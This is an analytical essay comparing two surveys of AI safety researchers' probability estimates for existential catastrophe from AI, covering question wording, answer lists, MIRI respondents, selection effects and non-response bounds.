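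In reply to Clarke, a survey specialist at the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggested that, unless the aim is to keep people out altogether, it is better to ask everyone for an answer and put the questions about expertise at the end. Analysts can then compare the results with and without the less experienced respondents.

Clarke found only weak correlations between some of the scenarios, which is a partial check on the overlap problem. If many respondents had disagreed only about whether to call a mixed event war or part 2, high answers for one would have gone with low answers for the other, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. But any respondents who counted the event in full under both would have made the correlation more positive, and the two effects could cancel out. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against one simple kind of confusion between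 a single pair of scenarios, but they cannot show that respondents understood the descriptions in the same way.

### Unplanned analysis and restricted data

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had not preregistered their survey, which would have meant writing down their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Clarke admits to mostly staring at the answers and hoping something interesting would emerge. The team did this twice, which took a lot of time, because readers of their first write-up found its conclusions flawed. Clarke thought they were a bit lucky that the data contained some fairly clear patterns.

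The lack of preregistration does not affect the medians and means, since calculating them takes little judgement. Clarke limited the warning to conclusions that go beyond reporting the estimates. The specialist from Rethink Priorities added that researchers commonly skip preregistration when they only want to explore what people think, although there was a plausible case for doing it anyway. An easier precaution would have been to invent a set of answers and practise the analysis on them before sending out the questionnaire.

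Limited access to the answers is harder to overcome. The team had promised to keep the raw results among its three members, so it couldn't bring in extra help with the analysis, which Clarke found frustrating. Even agreeing with all the participants on which summary figures to publish took some time. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, people could ask for the full paper if they explained why they wanted it, and the team might publish it later. Alexander's and Martin's accounts show that material beyond the public summary circulated.

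### Would interviews have worked better?

Clarke thought the survey should have included more open questions, such as what the major causes of an AI catastrophe would probably have been, and why. Clarke did not recommend giving up on numerical estimates. Several readers had found the answers to the survey's two open questions the most interesting part of the results.

Interviews were another possibility. An interviewer can check that the respondent means the same thing by "takeover" and ask about mixed events when they come up. An interviewer can also fix a bad question after a few conversations, whereas in a survey it spoils every answer. Interviews take longer per person, but the field was small, and Clarke thought that interviewing a substantial fraction of it might even have taken less time overall, because the team would not have had to perfect the questions first.

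The specialist agreed that open answers have significant advantages but warned against relying on them too eagerly. Respondents who answer in their own words may be using different concepts, which makes their answers hard to compare or add up. Analysts also have to decide what each answer means, which gives them more freedom to find what they expect. Open questions take much more effort to answer, and some people get tired or annoyed and rush, skip questions or give up. Those who give up are likely to differ from those who continue, which would bias the sample as well as shrink it. Marking the questions as optional helps only some respondents. Others write very long comments anyway and then complain about how long the survey took.

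Open-ended questions show what people think of without prompting, but they cost more in a large survey of the public than in a survey of 75 researchers who specialize in the subject. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, asked people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities left such a question out of its own large survey because it would have taken too much time and money.

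The objection about comparability is weaker than it sounds, because people who interpret "Superintelligence" differently are not giving comparable answers when they choose percentages either, and written explanations would at least reveal the difference. The specialist suggested separating the two methods, for example by holding interviews first and using them to design a survey with fixed answers. This seems the best solution to the problem Clarke described. The trial calls had already shown that people divided up the scenarios differently, but the team used the calls to adjust the wording, not to study how researchers thought about the risk.

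Later projects have faced the same choice. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gathered judgements from more than 270 experts and includes written comments alongside the probability estimates. Leaving the scenarios out altogether causes a different problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a later AI Impacts survey because it asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

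### Which findings survive

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett believed that their main findings held despite the survey's limitations, though Schuett also advised readers to treat the results only as signposts. Each view seems right for some of the findings.

The ranking of the five scenarios is unreliable. Their medians lie within 2.5 percentage points of one another, so the order could change if respondents classified even one unlikely mixed event differently. It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that war is exactly as likely as part 1, or to divide research money accordingly.

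Some of the disagreement among respondents must be real. A quarter of the people who rated "Superintelligence" gave it 5% or less, and at least one person gave it 70% or more. If they all had the same beliefs, at least 65 percentage points of probability would have to be on futures that this person counted as "Superintelligence" and the others did not. The broad definition of an AI catastrophe could explain the gap only if a lack of AI were about thirteen times as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI itself. Neither explanation is believable. Different readings of the question could much more easily explain the difference between the lower and upper quartiles, which were 5% and 20%.

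The 50% median for the three takeover scenarios combined is more reliable than the figure for any one of them, because it doesn't depend on whether a respondent calls a takeover "Superintelligence" or part 2, provided they count it only once. It still depends on how respondents classified wars that end in a takeover. The 20% median for "other" is a poor measure of how much the five listed scenarios left out, since some "other" answers resembled part 1 or misuse.

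Respondents' low confidence in their own estimates is also credible, though they may have been unsure about the questions as well as the future.

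## How likely did researchers think a catastrophe was, and why did two surveys disagree?

In the risk survey, the median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. In the scenario survey, the median estimate was a 10% chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including through war or misuse. The second outcome includes the first, so it can't be less likely, and the two results seem to contradict each other. Part of the gap exists because different people answered the two surveys. Differences in question wording and answer options probably explain more of it, though nobody has tested this.

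### The argument behind the risk survey

Bensinger's survey began with a disagreement over an estimate in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Two days after the draft appeared, Bensinger objected that this meant being about 95% confident that no such disaster would happen, when the world looked to him like one in which it would.

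He also worried more generally that people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, published low estimates of AI risk more readily than high ones because low numbers look cautious. He quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10% to the claim that researchers will fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future will permanently lose a drastic amount of its value.

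Carlsmith replied that this did not fit what he had heard from researchers outside MIRI. Shah asked whether Bensinger still believed the prediction and wanted to bet on it. On 1 May, Bensinger wrote that he was emailing Shah and might run a survey to check. He sent out the first copies two days later.

He had meant to ask one question, closely modelled on the prediction, and to send it only to technical safety researchers at the five organisations. Shah suggested adding Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the draft, proposed a second question.

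### Ten thousand researchers for 200 years

Both questions were about the chance that the future will be worth drastically less than it could have been. They differed in the cause of the loss:

- **Too little research:** humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research.
- **Unintended behaviour:** AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Bensinger used a thought experiment to set a standard for "enough" research. Suppose that people learn to run copies of human minds on computers well before anyone builds human-level AI. Ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, then each spend 200 subjective years on technical safety, for a total of two million researcher-years. Nothing else about the world changes. Respondents had to judge how likely the real future was to be drastically worse than the future of that world. Bensinger did not want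 them to compare reality with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

A catastrophe could be due to unintended behaviour but not to too little research. Perhaps even ten thousand researchers couldn't solve some safety problems, or perhaps companies would ignore the solutions. A researcher who expects a catastrophe of either kind should give a higher probability for unintended behaviour than for too little research.

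The 44 people who replied (38% of about 117) put the chance of a catastrophe from too little research at a median of 20% and a mean of about 30%. For unintended behaviour, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Answers ranged from one respondent's 1.9% and 2% to another's 98% and 96%. The first respondent thought humans were about 94% likely to build human-level AI eventually, and stressed that the low figures did not reflect doubt about this.

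### Four readings of two questions

Many respondents described their numbers as uncertain or unstable. The comments Bensinger collected in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* also show that respondents were not all estimating the same thing.

One respondent gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from too little AI safety research, but only 5% from unintended AI behaviour. They thought that safety research on an enormous scale might also fix coordination failures between people, and so prevent nuclear war or severe climate change. On this reading, a nuclear war could result from too little AI safety research even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

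Another respondent gave 15% and 30%, and explained that the first number depended on what the ten thousand researchers do at the end of their 200 years. The outlook is much better if they build the AI themselves than if they hand over a blueprint that the builders may not follow. The respondent assumed they would hand over a blueprint, and would otherwise have given about 30% as the first number.

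A third respondent gave 20% and 90%. This person was extremely worried about AI but did not think more technical research would remove most of the danger. They considered such research necessary but far from sufficient, and thought humanity would also need a major effort on a much wider range of problems.

The largest change came from a respondent who gave 10% and 50%. The 50% included futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI that does what people want. A nearly ideal future might require such AI, so in a trivial sense these futures are worse because AI systems are not doing what people want. On the most plausible narrow reading of the question, the respondent's answer was closer to 15%. The reading alone therefore changed the estimate by 35 percentage points, more than the 20 points between the two surveys' medians.

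A reader of the results suspected a simpler misunderstanding behind the highest answers. Some respondents might have estimated the chance of a great loss of value *if* AI systems did not do what people intended, rather than the chance of both happening. Another commenter knew at least one researcher who held views that extreme, and so expected that the people who gave those answers meant them. Each explanation may be right for some of the respondents.

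### Bensinger's prediction and the readers' forecasts

Bensinger tested his prediction on the 19 respondents who said they worked at one of the five organisations and did technical or strategy research. Eleven of them (58%) put the chance of a catastrophe from too little research above 10%, well below the 80% of researchers he had predicted would do so. If 80% of such researchers held that view, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer of them only about 2% of the time. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

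The prediction failed less clearly among technical safety researchers alone. Ten of the 15 gave more than 10%, and a random sample of that size would contain ten or fewer such answers about 16% of the time even if the prediction were true. The result also depends heavily on people who chose exactly 10%, including at least two of the five technical researchers who did not exceed the threshold. If Bensinger had predicted "10% or more", at least 12 of the 15 would have met that threshold, which is exactly 80%. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so the survey tested the prediction on only four organisations.

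Other people made forecasts too. A few days before releasing the results, Bensinger (2021), in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, published the questions on their own and invited readers to guess the answers. One reader forecast the mean for each organisation:

| Organisation | Too little research: forecast | Too little research: actual | Unintended behaviour: forecast | Unintended behaviour: actual |
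|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| FHI | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| CHAI and UC Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

All ten forecasts were too low, and the reader concluded that their relative optimism about AI had distorted the guesses. The reader still ranked the organisations in nearly the right order, with MIRI far above the others and CHAI next.

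These means come from very few people. Five respondents named MIRI, and 22 named one of the other four organisations, an average of 5.5 each. In a group of six, one person answering 80% instead of 20% raises the mean by 10 points. This could explain the difference between FHI and Open Philanthropy, but the difference between MIRI and everyone else is much too large.

Another reader forecast the responses on too little research by estimating two groups separately. The reader expected MIRI staff to make up about a quarter of respondents and give a mean of 40%, and everyone else to give a mean of 7%. Those figures imply an overall mean of about 15%, and the reader's final forecast was a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. The actual mean was 70% for MIRI and about 19% for people who named another organisation. The overall mean was twice the forecast, even though MIRI's share of respondents was smaller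 than the reader had expected, which should have lowered the mean.

Six people, including this reader, used an online tool to forecast the median answer to the question about too little research. Five guessed between 5% and 15%, below the actual 20%, and the sixth guessed 64%. Clarke, who had already seen the answers to the scenario survey, gave one of the lowest forecasts, 5% for both questions. Researchers in that survey had put the risk of any AI catastrophe at 10%, which was a good reason to expect a lower number for only some of those catastrophes.

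### The lower figures from the scenario survey

Clarke posted the scenario survey's estimates of overall risk in the discussion of Bensinger's results. Respondents had estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, counting any that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. They estimated this for all time, for the next 50 years, and for an imaginary world with much less safety work.

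In that imaginary world, AI safety and governance receive no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. The rationality community, influenced by Yudkowsky's writing, tries to reason more accurately. Many respondents belonged to one of these overlapping groups or worked for organisations the groups had founded or funded.

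| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk survey | Drastic loss from too little research | 20% | 30% |
| Risk survey | Drastic loss from unintended behaviour | 30% | 40% |
| Scenario survey | Any AI catastrophe, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Scenario survey | Any AI catastrophe, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Scenario survey | Any AI catastrophe, without further work by these groups | 25% | 32% |

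If the same people answered all three questions in the scenario survey, we can read the differences between the means as average differences in belief. On that assumption, respondents put a little over half of the total risk within the next 50 years. They also thought, on average, that future work by these communities would reduce the risk by 9 percentage points, from 32% to 23%. They may have overestimated this reduction because they were partly judging the value of their own careers.

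The risk survey began with an argument over Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070, which Bensinger thought far too low. The scenario survey's median was also 5% for the 50 years from August 2020, even though it covered wars and misuse as well.

The gap between the surveys is wider than it looks from their means, which were 23% in the scenario survey and 40% in the risk survey. On average, respondents to the scenario survey attributed about 49% of the risk to the three takeover scenarios and 25% to "other" scenarios. The part of the 23% that is comparable to the risk survey's 40% is therefore about 11% if only the takeovers count as unintended behaviour, or about 17% if everything under "other" counts too. This calculation is rough, because people who think the total risk is high may divide it differently from people who think it is low,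 but any reasonable division makes the gap larger.

The deadline cannot explain the gap, since neither the 10% nor the 30% figure has one. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The means of 23% and 40% would be least reliable if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread. Even then, the 17-point difference would be about 1.9 times its standard error (the typical size of the random variation in such a difference), and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. The real answers were less extreme, so chance is an even weaker explanation, at least if the respondents resembled random samples of the same population.

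### How much did MIRI matter?

They may not have been samples of the same population. MIRI staff were by far the most worried group, and they made up 5 of the 27 people who stated an affiliation in the risk survey, against only 1 of 43 in the scenario survey. Bensinger published enough figures to work out how much difference this made. For unintended behaviour, the respondents fall into three groups:

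| Group | Respondents | Mean | Respondents × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Other stated affiliation | 22 | 0.278 | 6.1 |
| No stated affiliation | 17 | 0.446 | 7.6 |
| Everyone | 44 | 0.40 | 17.7 |

Without the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, the mean falls to about 0.35 (a total of 13.7 across 39 respondents). Those five therefore account for about 5 of the 17 percentage points separating the two surveys.

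Some of the 17 people who stated no affiliation may also have worked at MIRI. Their mean of 44.6% would result if five or six of them answered like the declared MIRI staff and the rest answered like the people from other organisations. This is possible, since Bensinger had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI. Even then, removing every MIRI employee would lower the overall mean only to about 28%, still above 23%, a figure that also includes war and misuse.

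The surveys' medians also differ, so the surveys disagree about the typical researcher as well as the most pessimistic ones. MIRI respondents explain this difference even less well, because a few very high answers hardly affect a median. Among people who named an organisation other than MIRI, the median for unintended behaviour was still 26%, compared with 10% in the scenario survey.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also approached more small organisations than Bensinger did, and more groups for which AI was not the main concern. They looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. He guessed that his survey therefore reached more people who worked on alignment but had not thought much about forecasting the risk, and that the other survey reached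 more people who had forecast it carefully but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity.

This would not obviously make Bensinger's respondents more worried. He also invited current and former OpenAI staff, whom the scenario survey left out. Respondents who named OpenAI had the lowest mean of any organisation in his results, at 21%, so their answers narrowed the gap between the surveys. Staff at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy received both surveys, and their means in Bensinger's were 27%, 39% and 35%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's summary does not break down the scenario survey by organisation, so it does not show whether people at those three places had given much lower numbers nine months earlier.

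### A list with more room for low answers

Bensinger let respondents write any probability, while the scenario survey had them choose from 33 options ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen options were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. The middle option was 20%, and the median answer, 10%, was two options below it.

Bensinger thought this list made low answers look normal. Somebody who sees separate options for 3%, 4% and 5% but nothing between 90% and 95% may conclude that sensible people disagree mainly about how small the risk is. A respondent who vaguely feels that the danger is "moderate" may also look for an answer near the middle of the list, which here is between 10% and 20%. The low numbers also came first, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%. He doubted that the order mattered much, though it could have led people to start from a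 tiny number and adjust upwards.

The format of a question's answer can greatly change the estimates of people who rarely work with probabilities. When researchers gave college graduates examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages, estimates of the risk of human extinction fell by a factor of about a million. AI safety researchers are more used to such numbers, but they had little confidence in their answers about scenarios, and a list can easily influence the answers of people who are that unsure.

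Respondents gave a higher median, 25%, for a world without further work by longtermists and their allies, presumably using the same list of options. So they were not simply choosing the same comfortable place in the list each time. The list may still have lowered their answers, because that median might have been higher if respondents had filled in a blank instead.

The list has an advantage over the other explanations because it would affect ordinary respondents and so could shift the median. But nobody gave half of the researchers a list and the other half a blank line, so the size of the effect is unknown.

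### How much is "drastically less"?

Bensinger avoided the term "existential risk" in the questions because people often take it to mean only extinction. His phrase "drastically less" was also ambiguous. One respondent, who gave 20% for both questions, did not know whether it covered only a ruined future or also one far better than the present that could have been drastically better still. This person tried to "split the difference" and would have given a lower number for ruin alone.

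In the discussion, readers disagreed about how large the loss had to be to count. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach. A reader pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one in which most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger then checked Bostrom's writing and found a view similar to Ord's.

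A researcher might give a 10% chance to losing nearly all of the future's value because of misaligned AI, and a further 20% chance to losing between a tenth and a half of it. That researcher would answer 10% by Ord's standard and 30% by Bensinger's. These numbers are invented, but the two answers match the surveys' medians, so the difference in standards could explain the gap even if respondents held the same views.

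Bensinger left the threshold vague because he expected that a failure of advanced AI would almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value, so the exact threshold wouldn't matter. But it does matter for someone who thinks that AI might leave humanity with a good but mediocre future, and such people were probably more common outside MIRI. He later agreed that a number in the question would have been better.

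The scenario survey's definition was just as broad, which weakens this explanation. It included futures in which humanity survives but falls drastically short of its potential, so a careful reader should have applied much the same standard to both surveys. Clarke thought the definitions were similar enough not to change Clarke's own estimate, but knew that survey respondents often skip clarifications. Some may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, and a future worth less than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe. Both mistakes would widen the gap by lowering the scenario survey's figure and raising Bensinger's.

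### The forum debate and the person asking

Bensinger acknowledged that his own views might have influenced the answers. People tend to give answers they expect the questioner to welcome, and respondents could easily have known that Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, considered AI very dangerous. Some had probably followed his argument with Carlsmith. He also knew at least some respondents' names, which he removed before publishing the answers.

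It's harder to say which way the debate itself would have pulled people. Its readers would have seen Bensinger's claim that most researchers gave more than 10%, but also Carlsmith's 5% and an estimate of 1% to 10% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Bensinger had quoted in order to criticise it. Anyone who anchored on these figures would have ended up closer to 10% than to 30%.

Respondents who wanted to please Bensinger would have given higher answers, but his failed prediction suggests that this desire was weak. Respondents who had followed the debate knew that he expected at least 80% of them to give more than 10%, but 8 of the 19 whose answers he counted did not.

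Social pressure could also have lowered the figures in the scenario survey. One researcher who had probably taken part recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would put at only 10%, for fear of making the field look odd. This researcher gave the honest number anyway and believed the survey was anonymous. Others with similar worries may have lowered their answers, and would have found it easier to be frank with a colleague known for high estimates, such as Bensinger. If so, the higher figures are more honest, but the evidence for this is one person's memory.

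Bensinger's survey was also much shorter, and he suggested that it might have attracted people who were busier or less interested in producing good data. Clarke thought the gap came from a combination of the phrasing, chance, the forum debate, Bensinger's reputation and the larger number of MIRI staff. This seems right, though the answer list also seems important. Readers can use the published figures to calculate only how much of the gap came from MIRI staff. Measuring the other effects would require asking the same researchers both sets of questions and randomly varying the wording and the list of answers.

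### What the 10% does not mean

Alexander concluded in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that even people who work on aligning AI mostly put the probability of unaligned AI causing human extinction at about 10%. The figure is from the scenario survey, but neither survey included a question about that probability.

The 10% also covers war, misuse and futures in which humanity survives, so consistent respondents would have given extinction caused by unaligned AI a median of at most 10%, and probably much less.

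"Mostly" is misleading as well. Alexander himself reports that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The mean of 23% was more than double the median, so a substantial minority must have given answers far above 10%.

The 30% from Bensinger's survey can instead be misused to overstate the risk. It does concern AI systems that fail to do what people intended, but it includes futures in which humanity survives, and some respondents interpreted the question even more broadly. Shah asked readers not to cite the survey as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI" because he thought the numbers were far too fragile. His warning applies equally to quoting the 10% as reassurance.

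## Whom do the samples represent?

Neither sample represents AI safety researchers as a whole. Both surveys went to people whom the organisers, or their contacts at well-known institutions, considered relevant, and a little over half of the invitations went unanswered.

To draw a random sample, a pollster needs a list of everyone in the population and must give each person a known chance of selection. Nobody had such a list of AI safety researchers, or an agreed rule for who belonged on it, so both teams tried to invite everyone they could find who fitted a description. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), an AI Impacts catalogue that lists these two surveys separately from surveys of AI experts in general, gives the descriptions as "people working on long-term AI risk" for the risk survey and "prominent AI safety and governance researchers" for the scenario survey. A doctoral student in her first year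 of safety research would fit the first description but probably not the second.

### Who sent the invitations

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent their questionnaire to 135 named researchers, including independent researchers whom the organisations on their list had recommended. Bensinger relied more on intermediaries. At five organisations, including OpenAI, a representative passed the survey on to colleagues who seemed to qualify. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes, an OpenAI employee, had suggested.

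The representatives handled eligibility differently. FHI's representative included people in doubtful cases and thought that five to eight recipients might not really qualify. Barnes posted the survey in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members and told them to answer only if they met Bensinger's description. Members who didn't respond may have been ineligible or may have chosen not to take part. Bensinger's total of 117 recipients includes Barnes's guess at how many members qualified and a number that CHAI's representative gave from memory, so the 38% response rate is also rough. If eight people at FHI did not qualify and none of them replied, the rate would be 40%.

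The two lists of organisations overlap in only four places:

| Invited to | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Both surveys | CHAI, FHI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy |
| Scenario survey only | AI Impacts, Center on Long-Term Risk, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Future of Life Institute, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Mila, Partnership on AI |
| Risk survey only | OpenAI, DeepMind |

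The scenario survey did not reach the safety teams at two of the companies most likely to build the AI systems described in the scenarios. The risk survey reached both teams, but no respondent named DeepMind as their employer. Some of the 17 respondents who stated no employer may have worked there.

The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* is about why machine-learning researchers do so little about a danger many of them acknowledge. It cites the risk survey as showing that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations, including DeepMind, gave a probability of at least 10% for unintended behaviour. That is 91% of the 44 people who replied, or about 40 people. A reader commented that citing the figure without a caveat was like polling philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, and concluding that most philosophers do. The comparison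 is fair if someone uses the survey to describe machine-learning researchers in general. The essay did name a narrower group, but its readers still needed to know how few people in that group had answered.

### Entering the field, getting an invitation and replying

People passed through three filters before their answers reached either survey. They had to enter the field, receive an invitation and decide to reply.

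Self-selection into the field almost certainly raises the estimates compared with those of other people who know about AI, because people who expect a catastrophe have more reason to work on preventing one. A comment on *Survey of AI safety*, about a summit held in 2026, adds that people who think powerful AI is very far off have less reason to join. A weaker effect may lower the estimates, since people who consider a catastrophe unavoidable might see little point in the work.

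It is harder to say whether how people enter the field makes the estimates less accurate. In the forum debate on Carlsmith's report, Max Daniel described two possibilities. If everyone's estimate is an unbiased but noisy guess, the field attracts people whose guesses happened to come out high, and the true risk is lower than they think. Alternatively, some people may be better at predicting AI catastrophes or quicker to notice warning signs. If the danger is real, they will join early, and their estimates will be better than the public's.

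A survey of the field could produce the same answers whether its members overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose the available evidence supports a risk of 10%, but half of all people estimate it at 5% and the other half at 15%. If the more worried half are three times as likely to enter the field, its mean estimate is 12.5%, which is too high. If the evidence instead supports 15%, and only the worried half have understood it, the same mean of 12.5% is too low.

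Bensinger accepted Daniel's point but thought it could excuse only so much. If the credible range were 1% to 10% and four fifths of specialists gave higher estimates, he would conclude that something was seriously wrong with the field. Carlsmith cited strong selection effects as one of several reasons not to treat these researchers as equivalent to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The effect of the invitations is less predictable. Carlier and colleagues preferred respondents with views of their own, which probably raised the estimates, because people who dismiss existential risk from AI rarely spend much time on it. But this preference may also have screened out people who only repeat an alarming consensus. Bensinger contacted former OpenAI staff, which could have raised his figures if worried employees were more likely to leave, but the published averages do not separate them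 from other respondents. FHI interpreted the criteria generously, which seems to have lowered the estimates. At least two of its respondents were general staff rather than researchers, and their answers of 10% and 15% for unintended behaviour were well below the median of 30%.

One reader of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* asked whether only people sympathetic to AI safety had answered, and whether only sympathetic people within each organisation had received the survey. At MIRI, the whole research team received it, so any selection there came from hiring or from who chose to reply. At the other organisations, selection also depended on how a representative interpreted "long-term AI topics".

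Bensinger warned that people's views might have made them more or less likely to respond, but did not say which he expected. He checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had responded at a higher rate. Five of the 17 people invited there (29%) replied and named MIRI as their employer, compared with 22 of roughly 100 people elsewhere (22%). At the lower rate, about four MIRI staff would have replied instead of five, so the difference is trivial unless many of the respondents who named no employer also worked there.

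He also noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities tended to write more substantial comments, and he did not know why. Perhaps worried people care more about such surveys and so are also more likely to answer them. But these respondents may just have had more to explain, and comments from people who replied are poor evidence about those who didn't.

### How far could the missing answers move the results?

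We can calculate the most that missing answers could change a result without guessing why people didn't reply. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. If all 75 respondents answered that question, the 69% represents about 52 people. Another 60 people received the survey but didn't reply.

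The share among all 135 invited researchers must lie between 39% (52 of 135), if none of those 60 would have given the same answer, and 83% (112 of 135), if all of them would have.

The extremes are far-fetched, because they require all 60 nonrespondents to agree with one another. The majority holds among everyone invited as long as at least 16 of the 60, or 27%, would have answered as most respondents did. Those 16 would bring the total to 68 of 135, just over half. It seems likely that at least that many would have given the same answer, though the survey cannot rule out a smaller number.

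The same reasoning gives a much wider range for the risk survey. If about 40 of its 44 respondents gave at least 10% for unintended behaviour, the share among all 117 recipients could be anywhere from 34% to 97%. The median is even less certain, because most recipients did not reply and their answers alone could determine it. If all 73 of them would have said 1%, the median for the whole group would be 1%, whatever the 44 respondents said. In the scenario survey, a majority replied, so the median for all 135 recipients must lie between the eighth-lowest and eighth-highest answers that Carlier and colleagues received.

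Worst-case limits are much more informative when few answers are missing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if those who dropped out or skipped a question about extinction were always the least worried, the median answers would still be 5%. However, that calculation covers only people who started the survey, not those who ignored the invitation.

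The results are also uncertain because of chance. Bensinger tested his 2017 prediction on 19 respondents, of whom 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10% to a catastrophe from too little research. If those 19 were a random sample from a much larger group, a standard formula (the Wilson method) gives a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 77% for the share in that group. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true share in about 95% of random samples.

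A larger sample would have narrowed Bensinger's range of 36% to 77%, but not necessarily Carlier and colleagues' range of 39% to 83%. If Bensinger had drawn twice as many people at random and 22 of 38 had given more than 10%, the interval would have narrowed to about 42% to 72%. If Carlier and colleagues had invited 270 people and received 150 replies with the same split, the range due to non-response would not have changed. To narrow it, they would have needed answers from a larger fraction of the people they invited.

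The interval for Bensinger's 19 respondents also assumes random sampling, which neither survey had. If he had invited every relevant researcher and all of them had answered, there would have been no sampling error, but he had replies only from the people who happened to respond. The interval of 36% to 77% covers the uncertainty that would remain even with random sampling, and leaves out any error from the way people entered the sample. No one can calculate worst-case limits for this group, because Bensinger identified its members from respondents' descriptions of themselves, and it is unclear how many nonrespondents would have belonged to it.

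### The surveys beside individual estimates

Some researchers had also published estimates under their own names. Michael Aird set out to collect all of them in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). He had noticed many people knew only one set of figures, from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The survey apparently had just 13 participants, and nobody had corrected for the possibility that they were unrepresentative. He suspected the survey had nevertheless influenced major decisions, including his own change of career.

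A version of the database that Aird updated in May 2020, three months before the scenario survey, includes seven estimates for AI from named people:

| Estimator | What the number refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| James Fodor | Existential risk from unaligned AI within 100 years, by one route | 0.05% |
| Rohin Shah | Existential catastrophe from AI that works against humans | about 5% |
| Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse due to AI within 100 years | 0–10% |
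| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | about 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Share of the future's expected value lost because people fail to align AI | about 10% |
| Stuart Armstrong | Humanity does not survive AI | 33–50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50% |

These numbers measure different things, and some of the people who gave them put little weight on them. Christiano called his "kind of a random number" and said he would give different figures if asked again. Fodor offered his mainly to show how strongly he disagreed with Ord.

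When Bensinger published his results a year later, Aird compared them with the estimates he had by then, and they ranked about fourth highest of roughly 15. This surprised him, and he said fourth lowest would have surprised him just as much. One more person's estimate would rank among the four highest or four lowest more than half the time, since those are eight of the 15 places, but an average of 44 people should fall closer to the middle if they resemble the people already in the database. Many of the 44 should have resembled them, because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the organisations Bensinger surveyed.

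But the database is also a selective sample, because it contains only people who were willing to publish a number. *Database of existential risk estimates* warns that those people tend to be especially concerned about existential risk and so are arguably "selected for" above-average pessimism. If this were the only difference between them and Bensinger's respondents, the survey's estimates should have been lower than the database's, but they were higher.

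### Do people hold back high numbers in public?

Bensinger favored an explanation that had worried him before the survey, that people publish low estimates more readily than high ones. He thought the same pressure to sound cautious had led many scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID-19 in January and February 2020. Pessimists might also fear being blamed for a panic, or fear that a panic could lead to bad regulation or even encourage countries to race one another. People with unusual views can also expect demands to justify them, and may stay quiet to avoid the effort.

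Such pressure could affect which numbers people mention as well as who speaks up. In the debate under Carlsmith's report, Bensinger pointed out that Karnofsky had in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%". This lower limit was enough to justify the work Karnofsky was defending, but readers never learned his actual estimate and might remember 10% instead. Another researcher admitted to unintentionally giving lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI within ten years in two discussions with people who might have found high numbers off-putting, and realised this only afterwards.

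Aird objected that if people understate their estimates in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers. Bensinger's risk survey did, but three earlier anonymous surveys did not. The median was 5% in the 2008 conference survey, 5% in a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2017, and 10% in the scenario survey. Because all four were anonymous, reticence in public cannot explain why the risk survey's estimates were higher than those of the other three.

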